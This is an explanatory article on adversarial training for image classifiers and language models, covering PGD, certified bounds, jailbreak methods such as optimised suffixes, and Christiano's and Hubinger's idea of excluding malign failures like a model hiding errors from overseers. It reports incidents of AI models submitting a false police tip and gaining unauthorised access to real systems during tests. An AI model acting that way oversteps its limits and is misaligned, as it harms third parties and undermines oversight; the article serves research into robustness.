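# Adversarial training and relaxed adversarial losses

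## Deciding what must never happen, and why ordinary training does not ensure it

Adversarial training is a machine learning method for making a model behave well on the worst inputs it may meet as well as on typical ones. An adversary, usually another program, searches for cases in which the model fails, and the trainer then trains the model on those cases. The method developed around image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture, because small deliberate changes to a picture can make them name the wrong object. AI safety researchers have since adopted it for the more demanding goal of ensuring that a capable system never does certain things. Finding the exact worst case is infeasible for almost any model of interest, so practical versions substitute an easier problem. The training penalty derived from that problem is called a relaxed adversarial loss.

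### Loss and gradient descent

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters and usually written θ (theta). Training it requires a loss, a formula that compares the model's output on an example with the desired output and returns a larger number the worse the output is. For an image classifier, the loss is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The trainer averages the loss over a large collection of examples and looks for parameters that make the average small.

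At each step, gradient descent calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the average loss, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of steps, the loss is usually low. The procedure uses no information except the loss on the training examples.

Training can therefore miss rare failures. Suppose a model behaves well on most inputs but does something disastrous on one in ten million. A training set of a million randomly drawn examples has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no such input. In that case, the failure adds nothing to the loss, and gradient descent does not correct it. Over a billion requests, the model would fail about a hundred times.

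Another problem is that many different parameter settings can fit the same data equally well but disagree about inputs the data do not cover. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained the network design ResNet-50 fifty times on the photograph collection ImageNet, varying only the random starting point. On ordinary test photographs, the networks had an average accuracy of 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary test did not reliably predict which networks would do better on the pixelated photographs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, any two of the networks gave different answers about half the time.

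The spread among the fifty networks matters more here than the drop. If the training data were just misleading, we would expect all of them to go wrong in the same way. They went wrong in different ways, which suggests that an arbitrary choice at the start of training determined their behavior where the data did not. The same team found this pattern in a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease. Two versions that differed only in a random seed were similarly reliable on images from the four camera types used in training, but their reliability differed markedly on images from a fifth.

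Language models show something similar in their safety behaviour. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave small language models the same safety training and recorded which manipulative prompts got past it. When two models came from the same pretraining run (the long first phase of training, on general text), their weaknesses matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 for models from separate runs on identical data. The data strongly affected how often a model failed, but which prompts it failed on depended much more on the particular run. A low average loss therefore still leaves a large family of possible models, and the trainer can infer little from it about which one they will get.

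### The worst-case objective

One response is to change what the trainer minimises. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The letter x stands for an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and y for its correct label. The adversary adds a change δ (delta) to the input, chosen from S, the set of allowed changes. L is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the altered input, measured against the original label. The "max" means that the adversary chooses the change that makes this loss largest. 𝔼 is the average of those largest losses over pairs of inputs and labels drawn from D, the distribution behind the training data. The "min"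 means that training seeks the parameters that make this average as small as possible. Without δ and the "max", the formula is the objective of ordinary training.

Adversarial training has two parts. The inner search holds the parameters fixed and looks for the worst case in the allowed set. The outer update holds that case fixed and changes the parameters by gradient descent to lower the loss on it. According to lecture notes from MIT, an attack on a model uses much the same methods as training, but adjusts the input to raise the loss.

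For example, suppose a toy model takes two numbers, computes the score 2x₁ − x₂, and answers "yes" when the score is positive. On the input (1, 0.5), where "yes" is correct, the score is 1.5. If the adversary can move each number by up to 0.6, the inner search finds that the most damaging change is to lower x₁ and raise x₂ by the full amount. This gives (0.4, 1.1), with a score of −0.3 and a wrong answer. The outer update keeps the label "yes" for this new point and shifts the weights 2 and −1 slightly in the direction that lowers the loss there. The adversary then has to search again, because the worst point may be different for the new weights.

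The extra work gives the trainer a kind of guarantee that average loss cannot. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can fool the model. The guarantee depends on the inner search having found the maximum, and it does not cover changes outside S. It also concerns an average over starting points, so an attack can still succeed completely on a few inputs when that average is moderately low. This possibility shrinks away only as the average approaches zero.

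### The failure and the allowed set

Before adversarial training can begin, the trainer must decide what the adversary may do and which failure to exclude, so that the loss can measure that failure. For image classifiers, the failure is a wrong label. Mądry and colleagues let the adversary change each pixel value by up to a small fixed amount, reasoning that a person would still see the same picture. This limit only approximates what people care about. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values by more than the limit allows, although nobody would mistake the object for another.

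An assistant built on a language model is a much harder case. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it submitted a form claiming possible information about an unsolved murder, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. These were instructions, not a training loss, but a loss written from the same list would arguably have had the same gap, and no amount of searching for violations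 of the list would have closed it.

The set of allowed inputs is just as hard to define. An assistant may receive any text, and one that acts on a computer also takes in web pages, files and the results of its own earlier actions. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) argues that "harmful" output from language models is hard to define formally, and that researchers often place no limit on what the attacker may do, which leaves a search space too large and irregular to optimise over directly.

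*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and the aim is good average performance, from high-stakes settings, where a single action may be catastrophic. Misreading one blurred photograph in a thousand is usually tolerable. Much rarer failures can still be serious. In a 2026 count covering 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic found three incidents in which one of its models gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, or about one for every 47,000 runs. The circumstances were unusual. The models ran without the safeguards of the released products and, as Anthropic later explained, were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had in fact connected them to the internet. But failures this rare barely affect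 average performance, even though each one has a victim.

### Benign failures, malign failures and acceptable behaviour

Nobody can build a system that never errs, so a demand for good worst-case behaviour has to be narrower. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to narrow it. He argued that a guarantee about average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because powerful systems that fail catastrophically may do irreversible damage quickly. He thought the difficulty of worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might turn out to be impossible.

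The proposal depends on distinguishing benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system performs badly because it does not know how to handle an unfamiliar situation. Its behaviour may be erratic or may help an outside attacker, but it does not consistently work against human interests. An image classifier fooled by altered pixels fails in this way. In a malign failure, the system competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. An assistant that skilfully hides its errors from the people checking its work would be an example.

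Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case, but he was more hopeful about eliminating malign ones, partly because of how gradient descent works. Gradient descent makes a model competent only by adjusting machinery that affects the loss on training data. A malign failure requires competence, so it must use machinery that already runs during training, where someone examining the model's internals has a chance of noticing it. Christiano called this argument extremely subtle, and it does not establish that the examiner would recognise the machinery for what it was.

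The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. For example, a system might predict a person's preferences and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slight error in the prediction looks like ordinary incompetence, but the search would make the system persistently pursue the wrong thing.

Christiano set two conditions for defining the acceptable behaviour that the trainer wants to enforce. First, if a model always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average, its developers should have nothing left to worry about. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere should not make a hard problem much harder. These conditions are hard to meet together. A rule against ever giving a wrong answer is strict enough to meet the first but far too demanding to meet the second. A rule against printing a certain word is easy to satisfy, but it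 rules out almost nothing that matters. Evan Hubinger, who developed the idea in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, counted honest mistakes as acceptable, along with failing to do anything interesting, so a model always has the safe option of doing nothing. An overseer, which can be a person or a system, looks at what the model did in a given situation and decides whether it was acceptable. Christiano expected the approach to work far better with an overseer considerably smarter than the model being trained.

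Hubinger expected any safe system to add something like a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the ordinary loss, but gave reasons to doubt that this would be enough. The penalty would make behaviour acceptable only on average, and only while the inputs in use resembled those in training. A model that plans internally may also come to pursue an objective that differs from its loss function, even when the loss rewards acceptable behaviour. The fifty ImageNet networks show a milder, related problem, because they learned different things from the same loss.

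### Why trainers relax the search

The remaining obstacle is computing the "max". In the toy model above, the signs of the two weights give the worst change directly. A deep network has no such shortcut, because its loss, as a function of the input, has many separate peaks. Checking every possible change is infeasible even for tiny images. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each may move up or down by at most 8 levels of brightness, the allowed set holds up to 17 to the power 3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) classes finding the exact maximum as NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all instances of the problem in a time that stays manageable as they grow.

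Christiano illustrated the difficulty for failures in general by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2 to the power N seconds to find. The twentieth would then take twelve days, the thirtieth 34 years and the fortieth about 35,000 years. On this assumption, a thousandfold increase in computing power finds only ten more failures. A system in wide use may also meet vastly more situations than any adversary could try beforehand, and so may reach failures the adversary missed. Nobody has measured this doubling, but it shows why failures may still exist when an adversary finds none.

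Trainers therefore relax the problem. A relaxation replaces the exact inner search by an easier problem, often by enlarging or changing the allowed set, and it takes four main forms:

- A partial search tries some of the allowed set and keeps the worst case it meets, as projected gradient descent does by climbing the loss in small steps.
- A provable bound is a calculated ceiling that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the allowed set, whether or not anyone ever finds the worst case.
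- With altered activations, the adversary changes the numbers that pass between the model's layers and leaves the input alone.
- A description of a failure, or pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains X", stands in for an input that nobody can produce.

These substitutes err in different directions. A partial search can only underestimate the worst-case loss, so a low result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the loss is low. A low upper bound does prove this, but because a bound can only overestimate the loss, a high one may just reflect a loose calculation. For activations and descriptions, the direction of the error depends on what the trainer lets the adversary choose. Christiano wanted an adversary able to produce any failure that could arise naturally, and warned that one with too much control over the model's internals could trivially cause a catastrophe in any model, even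 one that would behave well on real inputs.

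## Searching over real inputs

A partial search is the closest of the four relaxations to the original problem, because the adversary still uses real inputs and the true loss. For image classifiers, the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Much of the later work either reduces the computation PGD needs or adapts it to text.

### How PGD training works

For one training picture, a round of PGD training goes as follows:

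1. The adversary starts at the picture itself, or at a random point in the allowed set around it.
2. It calculates how the loss would change if each pixel value rose slightly, then moves every value by a fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. If a value has moved further than the limit allows, the adversary puts it back at the limit. This is the projection.
4. It repeats the second and third steps a set number of times.
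5. The trainer makes the outer update on the altered picture, using the original label.

In symbols, with step size α (alpha) and limit ε (epsilon), each step of the search replaces the current change δ by

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)),\; -\varepsilon,\; \varepsilon\big)$$

The search climbs the loss, despite its name. The "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.

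Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The adversary could change each brightness value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by up to 8, in seven steps of 2. The network correctly classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered test photographs, and 45.8 per cent after a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training scored 95.2 per cent and 3.5 per cent. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by about 42 points and lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs by about eight, but the network still misclassified more than half of the photographs under attack.

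### Why the trainer may update at the worst point

The last step of the procedure needs justification because the worst picture may change with the parameters, so lowering the loss on the old worst picture doesn't obviously lower the worst-case loss.

By Danskin's theorem (1967), if the loss varies smoothly with the parameters and exactly one allowed change to the picture maximizes the loss, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at that change. The trainer can then treat the altered picture as a fixed training example.

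This rule fails when the adversary's options tie for the highest loss. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both zero, and the adversary has two options, with losses 1 + a + 2b and 1 + a − 2b. Both losses equal 1. If the adversary returns only the first option, a gradient step might lower a by 0.1 and b by 0.2. The first loss then falls to 0.5, but the second rises to 1.3, which raises the worst-case loss. A smaller step in the same direction would also raise it. Lowering a alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses to 0.9.

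The gradient at a worst case does not always give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* shows this with a counterexample to a claim by Mądry and colleagues. The general form of the theorem behind that claim, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) sets out for convex functions, uses the gradients at all the worst cases and every mixture of them. A remedy is therefore to collect several adversarial examples and look for the mixture of their gradients that lowers the worst-case loss fastest, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains for text models.

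Near-ties are probably not rare in practice, though exact ties may be. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found many separate peaks of similar height. No run found a much higher peak, which is a good sign for the search, but an update that lowers one peak could raise another that was almost as high.

The theorem also assumes that the adversary has found the maximum, which PGD cannot guarantee. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem does not strictly apply for this reason, though training seems to work in practice. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a search that stops well short of the maximum can give a misleading update. Mądry and colleagues offer a much weaker guarantee for local maxima. A local maximum is the true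 maximum within some smaller region, so the update makes progress against an adversary confined to that region.

Like any partial search, PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The 45.8 per cent accuracy above is therefore an upper bound on the network's worst-case accuracy, and a better attack could reduce that figure.

### Steps, starting points and cost

More steps usually bring the search closer to a peak, but each step requires another gradient calculation through the whole network. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that training with N steps takes about N times as much computation as ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation because it takes a single full-size step. For the toy model with the score 2x₁ − x₂, this step finds the exact worst case, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere.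 In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the allowed set, so a full-size step may land on a harmless input.

The adversary can also restart the search from several random points and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in this during training, since each image gets a new random start every time it is used. In testing, a more thorough search can noticeably lower the measured accuracy. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks had an accuracy of 93.2 per cent against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3 per cent against 100 steps from 20 starts.

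Wong and colleagues showed that the inner search can take little computation. Using FGSM from a random start, they reached 45 per cent accuracy against PGD on CIFAR-10 in six minutes on a single graphics card, compared with about 80 hours for the original PGD training. But most of that saving came from general techniques for fast training. With the same techniques, seven-step PGD reached the same accuracy in about 17 minutes. In just over an hour it reached 50.7 per cent, an accuracy their single-step versions did not match.

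### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also collapse abruptly. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports this in a network trained on CIFAR-10 with FGSM. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the network's accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1 per cent to zero, while its accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent. Anyone measuring only FGSM accuracy would have seen a sudden improvement. Wong and colleagues had named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

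The cause is the shape of the loss around each picture. Before the collapse, the gradient at the picture was a fair guide to the loss across the whole allowed set, and the average loss under PGD was never more than 5 per cent above the average under FGSM. At the collapse, the loss became strongly curved within the allowed set, so the single step used in training no longer reached the high-loss points where the model still failed.

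Wong and colleagues found that a random start raised accuracy against PGD from zero to 44.0 per cent. They thought it worked by showing the model a wider variety of changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by restricting PGD to changes that moved every pixel value by the full allowance. Accuracy was 50.6 per cent with this restriction and 50.5 per cent without it, so variety did not explain the improvement.

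They argued instead that a random start makes the average change to the input smaller, which keeps the single step within the region where the gradient is more reliable. Consistent with this, plain FGSM with a step of 7 brightness levels instead of 8 did about as well as FGSM with a random start.

In their experiments, a random start raised the largest workable limit from 6 brightness levels to 9, but accuracy against PGD was again zero at 10. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start only delayed the collapse, from the 20th pass through the data to the 70th.

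Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the allowed set. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) proposes a simpler remedy, switching to PGD for a few batches when the collapse happens, after which the model recovers. The trainer has to run a multi-step attack from time to time to detect the collapse. Wong and colleagues did this on a small batch of training images and stopped training when accuracy dropped.

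### Gradient masking

Catastrophic overfitting is a special case of gradient masking, in which an attack misses a model's failures within the allowed set because the gradient is a poor guide to them. It can make a weak model look robust. One of Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks scored 95.1 per cent against FGSM but 0.0 per cent against PGD.

The reported figures also contain warning signs that a trainer could have spotted without running PGD. The network was more accurate on attacked photographs than on untouched ones, where it scored 90.3 per cent. It was also more vulnerable to FGSM changes computed on a separate network with ordinary training, which reduced its accuracy to 53.7 per cent, than to those computed from its own gradients. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so a result like this suggests that the attack using the model's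 own gradients is broken.

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes a 2018 study that defeated many published defences and showed that they relied on masked gradients. Several of these defences processed the image before passing it to the classifier. PGD-trained networks held up much better under the same scrutiny, which is a large part of why PGD became the standard method.

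### Robust overfitting

Even if the inner search works well throughout, training for too long can make a model less robust on new images. Rice and colleagues repeated standard PGD training on CIFAR-10 and tracked the error on attacked test images. The error reached a low of 43.2 per cent soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), then rose to 51.4 per cent by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On ImageNet, with attacks limited to 4 brightness levels, the error rose from 62.7 to 85.5 per cent.

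This is robust overfitting. To detect it, the trainer has to attack pictures kept out of training. A stronger attack on the training pictures, which can reveal catastrophic overfitting, won't reveal robust overfitting because the model really has become more resistant on those pictures.

The best remedy Rice and colleagues found was to stop training early. This brought the error of plain PGD training down to 43.2 per cent, level with the 43.4 per cent reported for TRADES, a newer algorithm that had seemed clearly better. They chose the stopping point using the test photographs, so the 43.2 per cent is probably a little too low. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6 per cent when they trained it to the end. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms had therefore come from choosing a good moment to stop. Neither regularisation nor data augmentation alone did better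 than early stopping, although additional unlabelled data sometimes helped.

Robust image classification remained well behind ordinary classification in 2023. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, put the best accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs at 91.0 per cent. DiffPure, a leading defence that uses an image-generating model rather than adversarial training, scored 74 per cent on unaltered photographs and 43 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 4 brightness levels. That limit is small, and the test excludes rotations, stickers and other changes a real attacker could make.

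### From pixels to tokens

PGD relies on small changes to the input, which text does not allow. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Changing a token means replacing it with another one, whereas a pixel can be made one level brighter. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^90 possible strings of 20 tokens, and no continuous path connects them.

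Researchers have mostly studied the problem through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. In one approach, the adversary adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of the request and optimises it to make a particular harmful reply more probable. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Any successful suffix is a real failure, because somebody could actually send that text. But the search is slow. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the computation needed to train a text classifier built on the open model Llama-3.1-8B. Each training step with token-level attacks took about 20 times as much computation as a step with perturbed embeddings, even though the token-level method reused a pool of earlier attacks.

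Another approach uses a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies, which people can also do by hand. The resulting prompts tend to read like ordinary language, and the attacker does not need the target's gradients. But the automated search requires many runs of a large model, and it covers only the kinds of prompt that the attacking model tends to write. If that range is narrow, the target may learn to resist little outside it.

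### Continuous adversarial training

The much cheaper approach is to leave the tokens alone and perturb their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a language model first converts a token. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) uses this search to train language models. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective in roughly this form:

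$$\min_{\theta}\; -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde y \mid e(x)+\delta^{*})}{p_\theta(y \mid e(x)+\delta^{*})}\right] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, e(x) its embeddings, y a harmful reply and ỹ a safe one. The vector δ* is the change, within a small radius for each token, that makes the harmful reply most probable. The first term trains the model to prefer the safe reply despite this change. The second term uses ordinary requests x′ with good answers y′ to stop the model from refusing everything. The weight of the safety term is α.

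The relaxation has a drawback that PGD on images does not. Most points near an embedding correspond to no token, so the model trains partly on inputs that nobody could send. Real jailbreaks may also add twenty tokens or rewrite the whole request, which takes them well outside the small region that the adversary searched. Because neither that region nor the set of real jailbreaks contains the other, the loss on perturbed embeddings is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the loss under real jailbreaks. Only tests with real text can show whether the method works.

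Fu and Wang tried to explain why it might. They studied a simplified transformer (the network design behind current language models) that receives N worked examples of a linear relationship in its prompt and must predict the answer to a new one. In training, the adversary perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to ε. In testing, it alters M of the raw examples by up to ρ (rho). The training loss was too hard to analyse directly, so they replaced it with a simpler upper bound, found the model that minimises that bound, and proved that its worst-case error in testing is at most

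$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The σ (sigma) values are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches its input in different directions, and O means "up to a constant factor". Since ε is in the denominator, more perturbation in training lowers the upper bound on the error. This gives the theory the connection it needed between embeddings and raw inputs. It is still weak evidence about real language models, because the second term does not shrink as ε grows, the singular values may change with training, and the error may not fall when its upper bound does.

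The formula also suggests that very large and very small singular values are both harmful. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the spread of these values and called the result ER-CAT. They compared it with CAT on six open models. Each cell in the table gives percentages for the original model, CAT and ER-CAT, in that order. The first two columns of results show how often attacks succeeded, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

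| Model | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Language-model attacker (PAIR) | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7 |
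| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4 |

CAT trains models against attacks on embeddings, but it also protects them against attacks in real text. It reduced the success of both attacks on every model, including attacks written by a language model that played no part in training. However, the models often became much less useful, especially Mistral-7B.

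The case for ER-CAT is less clear. On each of the six models, whichever of CAT and ER-CAT resisted these attacks better also gave less useful answers. The tradeoff was good for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B but poor for Llama-3.1-8B. Fu and Wang gave the safety term a weight of 0.5 in CAT but only 0.1 in ER-CAT, which could account for some of the difference. When they varied the strength of the new penalty, the results changed little.

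### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT minimises an average loss, which can hide a few badly protected requests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, address this with a method called WARDEN. It keeps the same inner search but lets a second adversary shift weight towards the examples with the highest losses, within a limit on how far the weights may move from equal. Apart from a term that enforces the limit, the trainer then minimises

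$$\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]$$

where L is the loss on an example after the inner search, and τ (tau) sets how strongly the hard examples dominate. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. In a plain average, the hard one supplies a quarter of the weight in the update. With τ at 4 it supplies 48 per cent, and with τ at 1 it supplies 95 per cent. The more successful version of WARDEN recalculates τ at every training step.

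WARDEN's largest gains came with CAPO, a method related to CAT that compares the model's preferences with those of the original model and needs no separate set of ordinary requests. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 44.1 to 20.6 per cent, with almost no change in usefulness. On Zephyr-7B, the rate fell from 22.6 to 12.1 per cent, but the model's score on 40 simple, harmless requests also fell, from 97.5 to 47.5 per cent. Much of the added safety may therefore just have come from the model refusing more often.

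Zhang and colleagues measured attack success on only 40 harmful requests, so each request changes an attack's success rate by 2.5 percentage points. The smaller improvements they report could easily be noise. They also note that giving hard training examples more weight does not guarantee resistance to substantially different attacks.

### Making training cheaper still

He and colleagues tried to make both halves of the procedure more efficient, again using language models as classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam. For the outer update, they froze the model and trained only a small correction to the numbers it computes for each token in a middle layer. This correction is low-rank, meaning it can act in only a few directions, and on Llama-3.1-8B it amounted to 0.0066 per cent of the parameters. For the inner search, they computed the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter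 of the neurons in certain layers removed, then applied them to the full model.

Together, these changes reduced the computation per training step by an average of 29.6 per cent compared with latent adversarial training, which perturbs activations inside the network. The defence was weaker, though, as suffix attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent under latent adversarial training.

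Searching on a reduced copy of the model saved computation, but removing too many neurons made the training much less effective. In tests on a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B, suffix attacks succeeded 26 per cent of the time when the trainer computed perturbations on the full model, and 33 per cent when the copy lacked a quarter of those neurons. When the copy lacked half of them, the perturbations no longer transferred well to the full model, and attacks on the trained classifier succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

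## Training on a provable bound

PGD gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because even a long search can miss a failure. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts. An exhaustive search of the same set of allowed perturbations found a version that the network classified as a two.

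Certified training approaches the maximum from above. The trainer calculates a provable ceiling on the loss and lowers it by gradient descent. If δ′ is the change that a search found and L̄ is the calculated ceiling, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta', y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\;\le\;\bar L(\theta, x, y)$$

The order is reversed for accuracy, as *LiST* (2026) notes. Certified accuracy, the share of examples on which the model is provably correct throughout the allowed set, is at most the true worst-case accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under any attack.

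### Interval bounds

The simplest ceiling comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). It sends a range of values through the network in place of a single picture:

1. Each pixel gets a range with its actual value as the centre μ (mu) and the adversary's limit ε as the radius r.
2. A layer with weights W and biases b turns the centres into Wμ + b and the radii into |W|r. The bars remove the minus signs from the weights, because the adversary can push each value in whichever direction does more damage.
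3. A ReLU, a unit that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise, acts on both ends of its range.
4. At the last layer, the trainer takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible score for every other class, and computes the ordinary loss from those.

A tiny network shows how the search, the true worst case and the bound relate. Let the loss be f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), and let the adversary choose any x between −1 and 1. The loss rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and then stays flat, so its true maximum is 1. A search that starts at x = −0.9 and takes one step of 0.5 uphill stops at x = −0.4, where the loss is 0.6.

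For the interval bound, x + 1 lies between 0 and 2, and the first ReLU leaves that range unchanged. The second ReLU turns the range from −1 to 1 into 0 to 1. The upper bound on the difference is therefore 2 − 0 = 2. No input reaches this value, because the first unit outputs 2 only when x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is zero or less. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units receive the same x.

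Suppose any value above 0.8 counts as a failure. Then the model fails at x = 0, but the search misses it. If instead only values above 1.2 count, the model never fails, but the interval bound cannot prove this.

The slack grows quickly with depth. In *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, Kolter and Wong (2017) examined a small network with random weights in which one output could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85. Bounds computed layer by layer gave a range of −11.68 to 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were of little use for robust classification.

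Gowal and colleagues showed that this was too pessimistic, because training a network on interval bounds makes those bounds fairly tight. For their CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 8 brightness levels, interval bounds alone guaranteed a worst-case error of at most 68.4 per cent. A far slower solver, which can compute exact answers, lowered that figure only to 68.0 per cent. At 2 levels the difference was larger, 55.9 against 50.0 per cent.

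The loss was a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss from the last step above. Training needed a careful schedule, starting with all the weight on the ordinary loss and a limit of zero, then gradually raising the limit and moving half the weight to the worst-case term. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with this method, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training and 8.5 for seven-step PGD.

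### A tighter bound from linear programming

Kolter and Wong's own method keeps track of how the units depend on each other. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between l and u. If u is negative, the unit is always off and returns zero. If l is positive, the unit is always on and returns its input. Only an undecided unit, with zero inside its range, causes difficulty, because the graph of its output has a bend. Kolter and Wong replace the bent line with the triangle it spans. The output z for an input v must then satisfy

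$$z\ge 0,\qquad z\ge v,\qquad z\le \frac{u\,(v-l)}{u-l}$$

This is a convex relaxation. It lets the adversary pick any point in the triangle, including activations that no real input produces, but it turns finding the worst case into a linear program, which computers can solve exactly. In the tiny network, the second unit is undecided and its output lowers f, so the adversary makes that output as small as possible. The lower edges of the triangle are the ReLU itself, so the linear program gives exactly 1.

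Solving a linear program for every image at every training step would be far too slow. Kolter and Wong avoid this by using duality. Every linear program that maximizes a quantity has a related problem called its dual, and any solution that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid upper bound on the maximum, even if it is not the best one. They showed that the dual works much like the backward pass that computes gradients. The signal stops at units that are always off and passes unchanged through units that are always on. At an undecided unit, a positive signal is multiplied by u/(u − l), and a negative one by a factor s that the trainer may set anywhere between 0 and 1.

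In the tiny network, the choice of s amounts to replacing ReLU(x) with the line sx, which never rises above it. This gives f(x) ≤ x + 1 − sx, which is at most 2 − s for x between −1 and 1. Every choice of s is safe, but some are much better than others:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
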